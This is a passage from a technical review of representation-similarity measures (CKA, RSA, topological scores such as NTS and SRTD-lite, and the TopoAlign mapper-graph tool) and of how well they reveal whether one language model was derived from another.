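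Wang and Hu first compared the layers within each model. Within the Qwen, InternLM, Baichuan and Llama families, the models' NTS maps looked alike. With CKA, only the InternLM models showed this resemblance clearly. Nearly all the CKA scores within the Llama models were high, so there was little pattern to see, and in Qwen and Baichuan the pattern changed with fine-tuning.

Wang and Hu describe the NTS maps as family "fingerprints". But models in a family usually share an architecture and often have the same number of layers, which alone could make their maps similar. Maps of untrained models with the same architectures would show how much of the resemblance comes from training. Wang and Hu also judged the resemblance by eye, so it would help to check whether the maps correlate more strongly within families than between them.

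At layer 6 on TruthfulQA, most CKA scores between models outside the Llama family were above 0.8, even when different companies had trained the two models. NTS scores between families were also generally high, but they were more spread out, which made the families easier to tell apart.

Wang and Hu's most striking case is a model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on outputs from its much larger R1 model. CKA between the distilled model and its Qwen relatives was surprisingly low, while NTS-E was high. They conclude that distillation may change the geometry of a representation but often preserves its "topological backbone".

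### Why CKA scores crowd together

Part of the crowding could come from the bias of uncorrected CKA, which alone gives a score of about 0.80 for random layers of 4,096 neurons compared on 1,000 inputs. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured a score of 0.976 on random data with 8,192 neurons and 200 inputs, and the standard correction reduced it to 0.001.

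The bias is much smaller for real models, whose activations vary mainly in a limited number of directions. When Tang and colleagues compared 14 language models at layer 18, again with 200 inputs, the correction lowered the average score between unrelated models only from 0.718 to 0.646. The correction should make even less difference with 1,000 inputs.

Most of the similarity therefore seems to be real. Tang and colleagues took seven pretrained models, none derived from another, and found corrected scores between 0.61 and 0.80, averaging 0.69. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46. Training makes unrelated models more similar, as research on convergence would predict. The remaining 0.46 probably comes from the architectures and the texts. For instance, if many texts end in the same word, even an untrained model may place them close together.

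These results are hard to reconcile with the average of 0.22 that Zhang and colleagues reported for unrelated models. The choice of reference model may explain some of the discrepancy, because Zhang and colleagues used Llama-2-7b for that comparison, and the Llama family is the exception to the crowding in Wang and Hu's map. The dataset also matters, since the gap between derived and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only 0.5 on ToxiGen.

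A fixed threshold can't separate related models from unrelated ones when their scores are crowded together. Zhang and colleagues' method treats a CKA of at least 0.5 as a sign of common descent. When Tang and colleagues applied this rule to 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, it classified every pair as related.

The order of the scores can still be informative. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) standardized each neuron and then used CKA to rank candidate source models. The correct source came first in 15 of 22 cases and was among the top three in 21. In two versions of the test, a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one with probability 0.97 and 0.95. So a map full of scores above 0.8 doesn't show that CKA has lost the information about descent, although rankings based on it can be wrong. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, for example, the base version of Qwen3-1.7b had a corrected CKA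 of 0.685 with a separately trained Qwen2.5 model and 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version.

### Standardization and the choice of layer

Wang and Hu had to standardize each neuron to avoid very low NTS scores, especially for the Llama models. They mention this step only for NTS, so their comparison with CKA may involve different input preparation as well as a different measure.

Standardizing neurons could matter a great deal, because a few neurons in a language model often vary far more than the rest. Suppose one of 4,096 neurons has a standard deviation of 200 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. That neuron accounts for about 91 percent of the average squared distance and almost the entire CKA score. If two unrelated models each have such a neuron, and the two neurons correlate at 0.95, CKA is about 0.95² = 0.90, regardless of the other 4,095 neurons. Conversely, if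 fine-tuning changes only that neuron, CKA between a model and its descendant can fall sharply. Standardization reduces the neuron's share of the average squared distance to 1 in 4,096.

Unequal neurons could therefore explain both the high CKA scores between families and the low score for the DeepSeek model, without any role for topology. Computing CKA and RSA on the same standardized activations would be an easy way to test this. RSA is the more useful control for NTS-E because RSA and NTS-E differ only in which pairs they use. If the DeepSeek model were also close to Qwen under RSA, the minimum spanning trees would not be responsible for the result.

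The choice of layer also favours a clear result. Wang and Hu focused on layer 6 because it separated the models best, but they don't specify how they measured separation. They also show maps for layers 12 and 18 and for the second-to-last layer. A 7-billion-parameter model typically has about 30 layers, and the layer that best separates one set of models will probably separate new models less well.

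### Does topology preserve lineage?

A result from the same study is evidence against a preserved topological backbone. SRTD-lite, which compares the tree lengths of the maximum and minimum graphs, was 80 between the DeepSeek model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only 47 between InternLM2.5-7b and Mistral-7b, which are unrelated. SRTD-lite is at least as topological as NTS-E, yet like CKA it shows a large difference between the distilled model and its parent.

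Wang and Hu acknowledge that divergences of this kind are "not a robust lineage indicator" and recommend NTS instead. This weakens the claim in the earlier paper, *SRTD*, that SRTD has a strong ability to distinguish models of different origins. If SRTD-lite and NTS-E disagree about the DeepSeek model, the survival of its topology can't be the general explanation. At most, the order of short distances survived, and perhaps only after standardization.

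There is also some evidence that later training affects the topology of a model's representations. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) followed language models through saved training checkpoints in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*. Topological activity peaked briefly and then quickly stabilized. Different alignment objectives, which steer a model towards preferred behaviour, produced distinguishable paths. A measure sensitive to such changes may be useful for studying fine-tuning but unreliable for establishing whether one model was derived from another.

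The DeepSeek model's low CKA may be accurate, because a model can descend from another and still represent texts very differently. Heavy fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect, though. Zhang and colleagues found a CKA of 0.996 between Llama-2-7b and Llemma-7b, a descendant with 700 billion tokens of further training. The DeepSeek model is a single unusual case, so it can't establish which measure is better for identifying related models.

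A fair test would need many known relatives and a clear rule for success. Tang and colleagues' collection would be a good start. It has seven groups of eight models, including base, instruction-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions. The unrelated pairs include separately trained models from the same company, which are harder to tell from relatives than models from different companies are.

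Researchers could use some of these groups to choose the layer, the standardization and any threshold, then test the measures on the others. They would have to hold out whole groups, because pairs within a group share models and are not independent. Every measure should receive the same activations. CKA should use the corrected formula, and NTS should have a chance level computed from shuffled inputs. Researchers could then report a number, such as the share of related pairs that rank above unrelated ones, instead of an impression from a heatmap.

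Topological measures would also have to compete with simpler descriptions of a model. Tang and colleagues propose one that uses no clusters, loops or trees. It records how strongly each layer changes the activations relative to their size, how this varies from layer to layer, and how far the activations have moved from where they started. With a threshold of 0.5, it classified all 770 pairs correctly, though seven groups are too few to expect a perfect result everywhere.

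### From an interval to two questions

SRTD-lite may be a poor test of descent, but its intervals can show where two models differ. Each interval begins with an edge that joins two particular inputs in the minimum graph's tree. In the comparison of X = (0, 1, 10, 11) and Y = (0, 4, 7, 11), for example, the interval [3, 9] begins with the edge between inputs 2 and 3.

In a language model the inputs are texts, so one can read the two that belong to each interval. Wang and Hu published the texts behind the longest intervals for the two pairs of models above:

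| Models | Interval length | The two questions | The answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Qwen | 0.602 | Which relatives may you not marry in Canada? In the UK? | Parents or grandparents, both times |
| | 0.593 | Who is the bell-ringer of Notre Dame? Who is Leonardo DiCaprio dating? | No comment, both times |
| | 0.560 | What makes our planet unique? Our solar system? | Its basic physical properties are not unique, both times |
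| InternLM and Mistral | 0.277 | What is the best medicine? The best machine learning algorithm? | Time; deep learning |
| | 0.212 | Has Nigeria won a Nobel Prize? Do people in some developed countries eat much more beef than Americans? | Yes, both times |
| | 0.196 | Should you wash chicken before cooking? Can coughing stop a heart attack? | Yes, with a reason, both times |

The lengths are in units of the 0.9 quantile, so 0.602 is a substantial difference. In nearly every row, the two answers are the same or similarly worded. One model may place these texts together because of their answers, while the other separates them by their questions. A researcher could test this by writing new questions with identical answers and measuring the distances in both models.

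CKA can also be broken down by pairs of inputs, but 1,000 texts form almost half a million pairs. For the same texts, SRTD-lite gives at most 999 intervals, each with a specific range of thresholds.

Because SRTD-lite is symmetric, an interval doesn't show which model places the two texts close together. Finding out requires looking up their distances in both models. The two texts may also represent whole clusters. In the small example, the edge between inputs 2 and 3 marks the merger of {1, 2} with {3, 4}. If another edge between these clusters had the same length, the algorithm could have chosen it instead.

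### How a few pairs can distort the total

Wang and Hu argue that a few long intervals like these make the sum unreliable, and a single outlying input can be enough. They found such a case in 1,000 samples from StereoSet, a dataset for measuring stereotypes, where one interval dominated the sum.

The published question pairs do not show this problem. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the three longest intervals add up to 1.76, about 2 percent of the total of 80. For InternLM and Mistral, they add up to 0.69, or 1.5 percent of the total of 47.

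The larger total for DeepSeek and Qwen must therefore come from hundreds of ordinary intervals, which average about 0.08 in length, compared with 0.05 for the other pair. NTS reduces the influence of outliers, but outliers don't explain the difference between these two totals. Distillation seems to have changed distances throughout the representation. Reporting the total along with the share contributed by the longest intervals would distinguish a broad change like this from the StereoSet case.

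### Mapper graphs

A list of intervals still gives little sense of how the clusters in two representations correspond. Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *TopoAlign*, built an interactive tool that displays this correspondence using *mapper graphs*. A mapper graph summarizes a cloud of points in four steps:

1. Assign a number to each input, usually the length of its activation vector.
2. Divide the range of these numbers into overlapping intervals.
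3. Cluster the inputs in each interval separately, and draw a node for each cluster.
4. Draw an edge between two nodes if their clusters share an input.

Suppose the numbers are the positions in X and Y, the intervals run from 0 to 7 and from 5 to 11, and clustering joins inputs at most 4 apart. The mapper graph of X has two nodes, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, with no edge between them. The graph of Y has the nodes {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4}, and an edge joins them because both contain input 3.

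TopoAlign also connects nodes from different graphs if they share inputs, so it makes a paired comparison. Here {1, 2} in X connects to {1, 2, 3} in Y, while {3, 4} in X connects to both nodes of Y. The tool draws the two graphs so that connected nodes have similar positions, groups the nodes into matching regions, and labels each match with one of five patterns. X and Y show a *fan-in*, where several separate parts of one graph correspond to a single part of the other. The other patterns are the reverse, called a *fan-out*, a one-to-one match, a *crossing* of several parts on both sides, and a part with no counterpart.

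Yan and colleagues tried the tool on BERT-base, which they trained for six epochs to classify words, mostly prepositions, by their role in a sentence. After two epochs, one part of the graph mixed two uses of "like", and the model classified 64.5 percent of these words correctly. By the sixth epoch, the two uses had separated and accuracy was 100 percent. These words came from the training set, so the separation may partly reflect memorization. Yan and colleagues suggest that some later splits within a single category could be overfitting.

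Between layers 3 and 12, the trained model changed from grouping by word to grouping by role. In BERT-Tiny, a much smaller model, one region mixed three roles of "like", and accuracy there was 58 percent. BERT-base separated the roles and classified all the words correctly. A single similarity score could not have shown which words the smaller model confused.

Another case study used CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space, to build one graph of 5,000 photographs and another of their captions, one per photograph. The image graph grouped pictures of women and fire hydrants with other pictures of women, while the caption graph grouped their captions with others about fire hydrants. The two graphs had similar overall shapes, with nodes arranged in a chain. This is partly because both divided the inputs into the same intervals, based on the distance between each image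 and its caption.

The matches also depend on the settings. With the default weights, TopoAlign divided one region of the BERT graph at epoch 2 into seven matches. When Yan and colleagues increased the weight of the edges within that graph, the seven matches merged into one. They present the matches as starting points for exploration, not as a single best answer. They describe their work as the first application of topological data analysis to representation alignment, although Barannikov and colleagues had published RTD in 2022.

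Five researchers, four of them PhD students, tested TopoAlign in one-hour sessions with 30 minutes of free exploration. All five found the aligned layout useful for locating corresponding regions, but one initially assumed that node positions showed how close the clusters were. Opinions on the detailed view of individual matches were mixed. The study didn't compare TopoAlign with another tool or ask participants to find a difference known in advance.
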